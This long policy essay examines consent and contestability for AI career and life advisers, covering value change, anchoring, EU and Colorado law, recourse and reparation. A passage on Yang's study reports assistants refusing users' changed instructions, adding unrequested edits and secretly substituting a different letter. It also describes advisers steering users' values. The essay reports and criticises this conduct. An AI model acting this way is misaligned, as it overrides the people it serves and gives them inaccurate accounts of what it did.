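On Lange's account, this does not condemn Anthropic's retraining of Claude to be less sycophantic about relationships. Lange holds that flattery itself breaches a developer's duties, so the company would owe it to users to remove it. This argument works for plain flattery but less well for other increases in disagreement, which a company can easily describe as removing flattery. Lange would therefore require a stronger justification for such revisions and, where possible, a setting that leaves the choice to the user.

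### Agreeing with values that will change

Even with unchanging software and full disclosure, the advice might alter the values Nell would use to decide whether to consent. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements. These people and a control group rated the immorality of conduct at three points in time, and the shifts lasted. Changing someone's ratings is a much smaller effect than changing their life, but these conversations were short, and an adviser may have hundreds.

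If Nell consents beforehand, she protects her present values but binds her later self to a decision that self never made. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced a similar problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. His *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and lets all of them count. It compares this approach with several rivals, including the view that a person's utilities never really change.

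Leaving past selves aside, the calculation for Nell is short. Her ratings were 6 for nursing and 7 for philosophy at the start, and each path would raise its own rating, to 9 and 8. If *w* is the weight she gives her future self, the two paths score:

nursing = 6 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 6 + 3*w*

philosophy = 7 × (1 − *w*) + 8 × *w* = 7 + *w*

The two options are equal when *w* is one half, so nursing ranks higher only if Nell's future self counts for more than her present one. Somebody has to choose that weight, and if the adviser's designers choose it, they have settled the question Nell thought she was deciding.

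Giving weight to future selves creates a worse problem when an adviser helps to create those selves. Suppose three years of encouragement would raise the future nurse's rating from 9 to 10. Nursing would then score 6 + 4*w*, so it would win at any weight above one third. The adviser has made its own recommendation easier to justify by planning to be persuasive. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

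Approval afterwards has the same weakness. Suppose an adviser randomly assigns 200 students who are as torn as Nell, 100 to nursing and 100 to philosophy. For three years it praises the subject each student is taking and seldom mentions the other. After that, 85 students in each group say they are glad it steered them as it did. If their approval showed that the adviser was right, it would have been right to push the same kind of student in both directions. Their approval mostly shows that people grow attached to what they do, with help from an adviser that keeps telling them they chose well.

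The figures would be more informative if they differed. If 85 nurses were glad and only 60 philosophers, that would be some reason to favour nursing, though the adviser might just be more persuasive about nursing. The 15 unhappy students in each group are evidence against the adviser, because they dislike the result despite the encouragement. Approval afterwards is not consent, because nobody can give permission for something that has already happened. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient is justified by the emergency, whether or not the patient is grateful later.

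Repeated consent is a compromise that may not protect Nell from gradual changes in her values. If she confirmed each term that she wanted to continue, she would know more about wards by then and could still leave fairly easily. But if each term's advice shifts her ratings by half a point, she may approve every step by the values the previous step gave her, and end up somewhere she would have refused to go at eighteen.

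Repeated consent would work better if, at each review, the system showed Nell what she said she wanted at the start, in her own words rather than its summary. It would also help if she held the review with someone else, or after a few weeks without the adviser. Neither change would prove that her earlier values were better, and she may read her old answer and be relieved to have outgrown it. Repeated consent is still the best of the three, mainly because it gives her a chance to stop while stopping is easy.

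### Which self should the adviser follow?

An adviser that remembers Nell's values has to decide what to do when she contradicts them. Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values Nell started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she says now.

Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of her as she would like to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again asks whether to eat the meat dish a host has offered her. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that it isn't her aim. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be disowning it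 because it is hard to live by.

An honest user can help to separate the first two by saying "I never wanted that" when the adviser has made a mistake, or "I no longer want that" when their aims have changed. The third is difficult to identify because an excuse can sound exactly like a change of mind. If an adviser always holds firm, it will keep people to aims they no longer have, but if it always gives way, it will help them abandon their aims on a bad evening.

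*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives some support to the first worry. It notes that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future selves. In its simulations, stronger anchoring left the population worse off. Faster updating could offset some of this harm, but might make a real system swing back and forth. Because the people were simulated, these results illustrate the problem more than they show how large it would be in practice.

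Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has changed. The adviser might ask the vegetarian whether she used to believe that eating meat was wrong, what she felt when it reminded her, and whether she has kept to a demanding aim before. It must also be able to explain its own doubts. A small, well-explained change needs little defence, while a sudden and large one needs more. The adviser can't forbid the user anything, and if the evidence remains unclear, it leaves its models as they are.

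The discussion is also meant to guard against what Lang calls value hijacking, where the adviser supplies the values it was supposed to serve. A user who thinks the system knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. Lang would therefore have advisers influence users cautiously by default, keeping to factual claims unless the user wants more. But Lang concedes that it is unclear how informed consent to such a system could be, because nobody can reliably predict how an adviser tailored to one person will behave or affect her.

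Co-reasoning is better than either extreme, but it favours people who argue well. A philosophy student can explain fluently why she no longer values nursing. A tired care assistant who says "I just don't want it any more" may be just as sincere, but the adviser would keep basing its advice on her old values. Lang acknowledges that the case of people with little self-insight, or little capacity for long discussion, needs further work. People also sometimes change before they can say why, and being asked for reasons each time would soon become tiresome.

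### An assistant that holds people to their past

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when users try to reverse a direction they had worked out with an assistant. In one test, six models spent ten rounds discussing an executive's removal of a senior employee. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the position they had reached. Without this history, five of the models had written all 130 such messages. With it, the six models withheld 73 of 270. Claude Sonnet 4.6 delivered 4 of 45, while GPT-5.5 delivered all 45. But more than a third of the delivered messages contained unrequested changes, such as an added apology.

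Yang then tested the effect on people. In an invented scenario, 360 Americans worked with an assistant to write a letter supporting a start-up they had invested in. After a major backer pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted and differed between randomly chosen groups.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment |
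|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88% | 0% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier reasons | 60% | 0% |
| Quietly wrote a suspension letter instead | 12% | 75% |

People who received the substituted letter rated the assistant as no more likely to have questioned their decision than those whose assistant had obeyed. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, and 34 said they wanted to suspend.

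Those 34 are the closest thing to a real case of approval that steering produced. Overall, 70 per cent of people given the substituted letter ended up favouring suspension, compared with 43 per cent of those whose assistant obeyed. Because the assistants were assigned at random, the substitution probably caused much of the difference. The 43 per cent also shows how unsettled people were, which partly justifies an assistant that checks. Yang asked only after the letters had been sent, so we can't tell from the study whether people noticed the switch and accepted it or never noticed it.

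The second row of the table suggests that asking permission may not solve these problems, because the polite question reduced cancellations about as much as open resistance did. Some participants may have welcomed the pause, while others may have been put off by the extra step, since the assistant that asked first didn't include a draft in its reply. The investment was also fictional, so people had little reason to persist.

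Yang concludes that a user's current instruction should govern as long as it is permissible, that systems should reserve such checks for high-stakes cases, and that they must point out any departure from a request. This conflicts with Lang less than it seems to. If Nell asks for a letter withdrawing from her course, the assistant can write the letter as requested and add separately that in March she asked to be reminded how much she had enjoyed the children's ward. It may still have doubts about whether she has changed, but it may not act on them.

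A person can also authorise an adviser to hold her to an earlier aim. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had set the rule himself, knew it was in force, and could have ended it by telling the assistant.

### Stating what a prediction can't settle

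Consent to advice also depends on how certain the advice looks. Ji asks for "existential honesty", meaning that an adviser should state which values its recommendation assumes, what it can't know, and which alternatives it has made harder to see. Giving a margin of error isn't enough, because an adviser can be honest about a forecast's uncertainty and still treat the value of the outcome as settled.

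Suppose a system tells Nell that 90 per cent of similar students find work after studying nursing, give or take three points, and 70 per cent after studying philosophy. On Ji's view, the system should also tell her that it counted any job as success, that it left out courses combining the two subjects, and that other students' records cannot show whether she will be glad she became a nurse.

The last statement is true of every such decision, so a company could attach it to every reply. Users would then stop reading it as quickly as they forget warnings about flattery. The other two are more useful because they are specific. Nell can ask for the figures again with only graduate jobs counted, or look up the combined courses. A list of uncertainties may also discourage someone with no other adviser, so the system could suggest a way to reduce them, such as a week on a ward.

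### Children and their parents

A young child can't give informed consent, and an older one can give it only for some decisions. In medicine, parents usually give permission, and a child old enough to follow an explanation gives or withholds her own agreement, known as assent. In England, since the *Gillick* case of 1985, a child under sixteen who understands a treatment well enough can consent to it herself.

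How much a child's refusal of AI guidance should count depends on what she is refusing. A nine-year-old's refusal to do fractions doesn't end her maths lessons, and her parents and school may reasonably choose the tutor. A thirteen-year-old who doesn't want a chatbot to remember what she tells it about her friends has a much stronger claim. In that case, it makes sense to require both her agreement and her parents', so that either can say no.

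Parents also shouldn't be able to set the adviser's aim in secret. A father may tell his daughter that he hopes she will study law. But if he secretly instructed her chatbot to steer her toward law, he would be consenting on her behalf to an influence she had no chance to resist. Holding her future open in trust, in Feinberg's sense, gives him authority to protect her from bad advisers, but not to recruit one.

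Xu and colleagues generally oppose sorting users into vulnerable groups, but they accept that age matters in itself. The main risk to children is that a system shapes what they expect from relationships before they can question it, and this often leaves no sign in the conversation. A girl who has taken her worries to a chatbot since she was eight may never complain, because she has little to compare it with. Stricter defaults for children therefore have to apply before there is evidence of distress.

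When children in a medical study come of age, researchers generally have to ask for their own consent if the study is still collecting data about them. An AI adviser should likewise ask a student for consent when he turns eighteen. He should learn what his tutors and chatbots have stored and inferred about him, who set their aims, and whether any of it still affects the advice he gets. Until he answers, the adviser should stop using the childhood record. Otherwise his slow progress in fractions at ten could still lower the starting estimate of his ability in a statistics course.

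Deleting the record outright would be too hasty, since he may want it and some of it may help him. Many people turn eighteen while choosing a degree, so the system should explain the choice some months earlier, when losing the history for a while would do less harm.

### A scheme people could use

A workable scheme would begin with a short statement of what the adviser is for and who pays for it, such as "This service helps you finish your degree, and your university pays for it." A student who reads that can see why the adviser might be slow to suggest transferring. Users would then give separate permissions for the adviser to advise, remember and act, since they may want one without the others.

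| Permission | What she learns first | If she ignores the request | When the system asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on major decisions | What it counts as success, and what it can't predict | It answers questions but makes no recommendations | Once a year, and when its aim or behaviour changes materially |
| Remember | What it stores and infers, and who can see it | It keeps nothing between conversations | Once a year, and at eighteen |
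| Act for her | Which actions, and up to what cost | It prepares drafts that she sends herself | Before any step that is costly to undo |

People's mixed feelings about memory are one reason for the separation. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of participants worried about companies profiling their values, yet by the end of the study many thought more highly of chatbots as a way to understand their own thoughts and feelings. The paper argues that a privacy policy isn't enough to establish consent to such profiling. It also recommends treating a person's present values as a starting point she may want to move on from, which is consistent with asking for consent again.

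Anyone who stops using an AI adviser should be able to take her records with her, including what she said she wanted and the adviser's main recommendations and reasons. A human counsellor or a rival system could then continue the work. Without access to these records, her yearly consent means less the longer she stays. Sharma and colleagues add that standard tests of how much different assistants weaken users' judgement would support genuine consent, since people could compare assistants before choosing one.

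Most people will probably click "agree" without reading any of it, and Yang's result suggests that asking has a drawback even when they do read. Medicine has a similar difficulty. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, cite many studies in which participants in clinical research had a variable and often poor understanding of the risks. On the standard view, their consent was invalid. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue instead that consent can be valid even if the person hasn't understood everything the other side had a duty to disclose.

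If consent requires only that the company hide nothing from the user, a careless click may be enough to permit an app to store her conversations. But the click is very weak evidence that she has thought about where the app's advice is leading her. The company may cite it if she asks why her data was kept, but not if she asks how the advice led her into nursing.

The scheme can also be built for people who don't read the requests. Someone who dismisses every request would get an adviser that forgets, recommends nothing and sends nothing, so she would lose little more than some convenience. The requests would have to be rare, because asking before each piece of advice could interrupt a regular user several hundred times a year. A yearly review and a question before each irreversible step might come to four or five requests. Some duties shouldn't depend on the user's permission. On Lange's account,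 a developer mustn't put its interest in keeping her engaged above her own interests, and it can't remove that duty by disclaiming it in a contract.

Lange's argument covers only people who choose to use an assistant. An Austrian jobseeker who needed the employment service to pay for her training could hardly have refused its score, so clicking "agree" would not have shown what she wanted. The same is true of most school pupils and of patients whose insurer uses a prediction. Institutions with that kind of power should still explain their systems, but they can't use consent to justify them.

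## How a person could challenge AI advice

A jobseeker whose consent to being scored means little still needs a way to dispute the score. Contestability means that a person can, in practice, question a system's output and have it reconsidered. Decisions are easier to contest than advice, because a decision has a date and an official author. A patient whose insurer stops paying for her care knows whom to appeal to and by when, but someone who has followed AI advice for years may have no decision to appeal.

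Leila, an invented student, is fifteen and has to choose subjects for her last years at school. The school's guidance software gives her a 51 per cent chance of completing an engineering degree and lists health sciences first. Her teacher shows her the list, and she drops physics. For two years she asks a chatbot about health careers, and it answers helpfully. At seventeen she visits a workshop that makes artificial limbs and decides she wants to be an engineer, but the universities she can afford require physics. If a university rejects her, she can appeal, but the university will only have applied a sensible entry rule and will have had no part in the advice she received at school or from the chatbot.

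### What Leila could dispute

Suppose the software used this formula and recommended engineering to pupils with a forecast of at least 0.60:

chance of completing engineering = −0.40 + 0.010 × maths mark + 0.005 × physics mark

Leila's forecast was 0.51, based on marks of 62 in maths and 58 in physics. She might find that the physics mark was wrong because a teacher had typed 58 instead of 68. Correcting it raises her forecast to 0.56, which is still too low.

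She might then dispute the prediction. Perhaps the formula's forecasts are too low for pupils from schools without a proper laboratory, who catch up at university. Her own case can't prove this, because a forecast of 56 per cent is compatible with both success and failure. Someone would have to compare forecasts with results for many such pupils.

Leila might instead object to the goal. The software ranked degrees by the chance of completing them, but she might prefer a risky attempt at engineering to a safe one at health sciences. Even perfect data and forecasts would not answer that objection.

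Finally, the list may have left out options, such as an engineering apprenticeship or a degree with a foundation year that teaches physics to people who dropped it. A pupil is least likely to notice this problem because everything on her screen may be correct.

### Rights to contest, contestable design and recourse

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest significant AI decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that officials must give people notice and a fair hearing before taking something important from them. They want this right in addition to general rules and audits, which may improve a system without helping the people it has already harmed.

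Kaminski and Urban distinguish precise rules from flexible standards, and rights to a procedure from rights to a particular outcome. A rule might give Leila's school thirty days to reply, while a standard would require a reply within a reasonable time. If she has only a right to a hearing, the school can hear her and change nothing. She also needs grounds that entitle her to win, such as a wrong mark. Kaminski and Urban's proposal is about decisions, so it would have to be extended to cover advice she chose to follow.

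Other researchers want designers to make systems open to challenge from the start. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) collects features that would help, including explanations, interactive controls, ways to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. Leila's software could have let her change the criteria it used to rank degrees. This control would have been most useful before she dropped physics, but a fifteen-year-old with no strong view about engineering might never have used it.

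Algorithmic recourse means telling people what change would alter a system's result. Ustun, Spangher and Liu's *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019) gives a method for finding the easiest change among the things a person can alter. With her physics mark corrected, Leila needs another 0.04, which she could get from four more marks in maths or eight in physics. If the formula had penalised her for her parents' income, she could have done nothing about that penalty.

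Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) add that changing one thing often changes others. If the practice that raises Leila's maths mark by three also raises her physics mark by two, that practice alone takes her to 0.60. Knowing this at fifteen would have been much more useful to her than a list with health sciences at the top, because she could have kept physics for a term and tried to reach 0.60.

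But recourse can't settle a dispute about the goal. Advice to gain three marks assumes that the chance of completing a degree is the right reason to choose it, which Leila rejects. Such advice might also strengthen the software's influence, because a pupil who spends a year raising her forecast may come to treat it as the measure of what suits her. Ji argues more generally that recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the target, whereas in choices like Leila's the person also needs to ask how that target came to seem desirable. Leila would need to see the degrees ranked by something else, such as how easily she could switch later, and be free to reject every ranking.

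### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that supply AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. In education, the list covers systems meant to decide admission, to assess the level of education a person will receive or can access, or to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning. It also covers software that monitors students for cheating in tests. In employment, it covers systems used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers.

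Leila's guidance software probably belongs on this list, because it used marks to judge what education suited her. An adaptive tutor like Tom's might too. Austria's career chatbot is harder to classify, because it doesn't recruit anyone or assess students for a school. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that this year's amendments added no new high-risk uses.

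Article 5 bans some practices in any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. They include using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. These practices are banned only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that frightened teenagers out of university to sell them a course might meet this test. Leila's software openly gave her a poor forecast, which is bad advice but not manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission concluded in May 2026 that it was still too early to assess how the bans were working.

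Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leila's school could reply that it gave advice and she made the decision. A pupil who follows a high-risk system's advice may therefore have no right to an explanation. Even if Leila got one, Article 86 would not oblige the school to change anything.

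The amendments also changed several dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the new dates, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists them alongside the unchanged ones.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 5's original bans, including those on manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date, which covers Article 86 |
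| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including education and employment |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

Article 86 has formally applied since August, but the rules that classify a school's software as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a school could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

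If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, when a girl who is fifteen now will be about nineteen. A private school that keeps using an unchanged older system might never have to comply.

### Does a general chatbot fall under these rules?

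The AI Act applies to OpenAI even though the company is based in America. The scope provision in Osborne Clarke's annotated text of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. But Annex III depends on a system's intended use, and companies don't generally offer ordinary ChatGPT as a tool for assessing pupils. When Leila asks it about careers at home, no school or employer is using it to decide anything about her, so the high-risk rules and Article 86 probably don't help her. Article 5 still applies, as does a separate duty to make clear that she is talking to an AI.

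This would change if her teacher pasted the whole class's marks into the chatbot and asked which pupils should take physics. The school would then be using the chatbot for a purpose on the list. Under the high-risk rules, an organisation that repurposes a general system in this way can become responsible for the provider's duties as well as its own. The teacher may see little difference between this and asking for help with a lesson plan.

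The GDPR would also give Leila the rights to obtain the personal data a company holds about her and to correct errors in it. She could use these rights to get a copy of two years of conversations, but not to make anyone reconsider the advice.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026, the National Law Review reports. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

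The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as education, employment, insurance and public benefits. A score or recommendation meets this test if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even when a human makes the final decision. If a person loses an opportunity or gets much worse terms, the organisation must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong facts and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, and must look at the original evidence rather than simply adopt the system's output.

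This definition of review would have answered many of the doubts about Austria's advisers, at least on paper. But the law doesn't require anyone to correct predictions, scores or opinions. Leila could have her physics mark changed from 58 to 68, but she would have no right to a different formula. A reviewer could disregard the forecast, but only if there were a decision to review. Leila would have a good argument for a review if the school had refused her a place in advanced physics because of her forecast, but she probably doesn't have one because the school only recommended another path.

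The law also excludes "classroom personalization" when it doesn't materially influence access to an opportunity. One extra fractions problem easily qualifies, but three years of them could leave Tom a full year behind. Chatbots that give information or recommendations are also excluded if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their usage policy prohibits such use. A company can meet the policy condition by adding a sentence that most users will never read.

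The Colorado Department of Law's draft of the detailed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make explanations more useful. If a score was a main reason for a bad outcome, the person would learn the score and the data behind it. An organisation couldn't simply cite its "internal standards". The department revised this August draft in October, so the final wording may differ.

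Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the first year. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals can't sue and that many of the organisations most likely to use such technology are exempt.

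California's new rules start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Where the rules apply, a business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. California therefore gives people a stronger right but covers fewer systems. It probably wouldn't cover the guidance software, because Leila's teacher is involved.

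Colorado's separate law on chatbots also takes effect in January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, companies must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence and not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. These requirements don't let a user dispute career advice. But the Colorado Department of Law's August draft defines a continuous interaction as one that can run across several conversations. A legislator who wanted to regulate long-term advice could start from that definition rather than from a single decision.

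### A record, a reviewer and a remedy

Leila can challenge the advice at seventeen only if somebody kept the right records when she was fifteen. The records she needs depend on what she disputes.

| What she disputes | Record she needs | Who could review it | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her marks as the software received them | School staff with the original marks | Correct the mark and rerun the forecast |
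| Prediction | The version of the formula and its results for similar pupils | An independent statistician | Correct the formula and tell other pupils it underrated |
| Goal | What the list counted as success, and who chose that | A counsellor from outside the school | Rank the degrees again by what matters to her |
| Missing options | The options the software considered and its reasons for dropping any | The same counsellor | Show her the apprenticeship and the foundation year |

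No expert can rule that Leila ought to prefer a safe degree, so in a dispute about the goal, the counsellor reviewing the advice can only check whether the software disclosed its goal and whether she had a real chance to choose another.

Existing rules on records would help her only partly. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could be eighteen months too short. Colorado requires organisations to keep compliance records for three years after a consequential decision, but the school's advice alone may not count as one. The simplest solution is for the school to give the pupil a copy of the list, the forecast and the reasons on the day it advises her. The school should also keep its own copy in case she loses hers. It can seal that copy so that no later adviser uses it unless she agrees.

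None of the reviewer's actions in the table would teach Leila any physics. To reopen the path, she needs a place on an intensive physics course, a university willing to accept it, and perhaps an extra year of funding. The school can't order a university to admit her, so the school and the university would have to agree on a route in advance. The university could reasonably insist that she pass the same physics exam as everyone else.

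### The cost of repairing lost alternatives

Ji proposes "counterfactual reparation" for such cases. Institutions would keep lasting records of the assumptions behind their recommendations, let people revisit AI-influenced choices, and give second chances when a path fails. They would also be accountable for overconfident guidance and help people return to paths that earlier advice had steered them away from. This is more ambitious than recourse because it covers the engineering career Leila might have had as well as the forecast she received, though it is hard to show that she would have had that career.

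Suppose that 40 of 100 pupils like Leila would choose engineering without the software, but only 25 do so after seeing its list. If the software pushed nobody towards engineering, it changed the choices of 15 of the 75 who went elsewhere. Leila is one of those 75, so on this evidence there is a one-in-five chance that it changed hers. A court that required her to prove that the software more likely than not changed her choice would reject her claim. It would also reject the other 74 claims if they rested on the same evidence, even though 15 of the 75 pupils would be right. If Leila's corrected forecast of 56 per cent held for all 15, only about eight of them would have finished the degree.

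A written record of what a pupil wanted before seeing any ranking could change the result. In a hypothetical group of 100 pupils, all wrote down beforehand that engineering was their first choice. Without the software 80 would have chosen it, but with the software 45 did. Of the 55 who went elsewhere, 35, or 64 per cent, did so because of the software. A pupil among those 55 could use her dated note to show that the software probably changed her choice. Leila has no such note because she had no strong view at fifteen, which may also have made her easier to influence.

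To get figures like these, schools would have to hide the rankings from a random group of pupils. This would show how many choices the software changed, but not which pupils would have chosen differently. A better scheme would therefore offer second chances without asking anyone to prove what would have happened. If a physics course costs €3,000 and 20 of the 75 want it, the total cost is €60,000, or €600 for each of the 100 pupils who saw the list.

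Some of the 20 will simply have changed their minds. That is also a good reason to learn physics, and it would be unfair to exclude a pupil who was talked out of engineering by her uncle rather than an algorithm. But a scheme open to everyone is ordinary education policy and no longer holds the software company responsible. The public could pay for the courses and recover part of the cost when a company's advice was faulty, for instance because it hid its goal or overstated its certainty. The company shouldn't be liable just for changing a pupil's choice, since good advice does that too.

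Money also can't restore everything on Ji's list of losses, which includes time, confidence and relationships. Leila will start university a year later than her friends. Ji therefore also wants systems to keep alternatives visible before people commit. The school could have had the software warn Leila, at almost no cost, that dropping physics would rule out most engineering degrees.

### Would companies stop giving advice?

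Heavy duties could lead companies to withdraw advice from the people who most need it. If a chatbot stopped discussing university choices, a family with a paid consultant would lose little, but Zhang Qi, the driver in Guangzhou, would lose the only help he could find. Human review would be the most expensive duty. For a chatbot with 1.5 million career conversations a day, one hour-long review for every thousand conversations would require about 200 full-time staff. A charity with a free adviser could not afford that, and a large company could but might prefer to have the chatbot decline the question.

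The available evidence for this worry concerns decisions more than advice. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that employers couldn't use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its supplier can't give the main reasons for each result. Rejected applicants may be better off without a tool that nobody can explain. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. These are fair requests, but they don't show that anyone would stop giving advice. Austria's employment service abandoned its score after a long legal dispute but has kept its chatbot running despite public criticism.

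Colorado has largely avoided the problem by leaving general chatbots out of its law on AI decisions. People with no other adviser can still get a chatbot's advice, but that law gives them no right to dispute it. Lighter duties would give them some protection without much risk that companies would withdraw the advice. A chatbot could date its main recommendations and let users correct what it remembers about them, in addition to providing the portable records and stated aims that proper consent would require. Software can automate all of this, so the cost per user would be small.

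Schools, employment services and insurers should be mainly responsible for human review and second chances, because they control the places and the money. A chatbot company could admit that its advice to Leila was poor, but it couldn't put her in a physics class, as her school could. It would also be harder for the school to stop giving advice, because it has to help its pupils choose their subjects whether or not it uses software.
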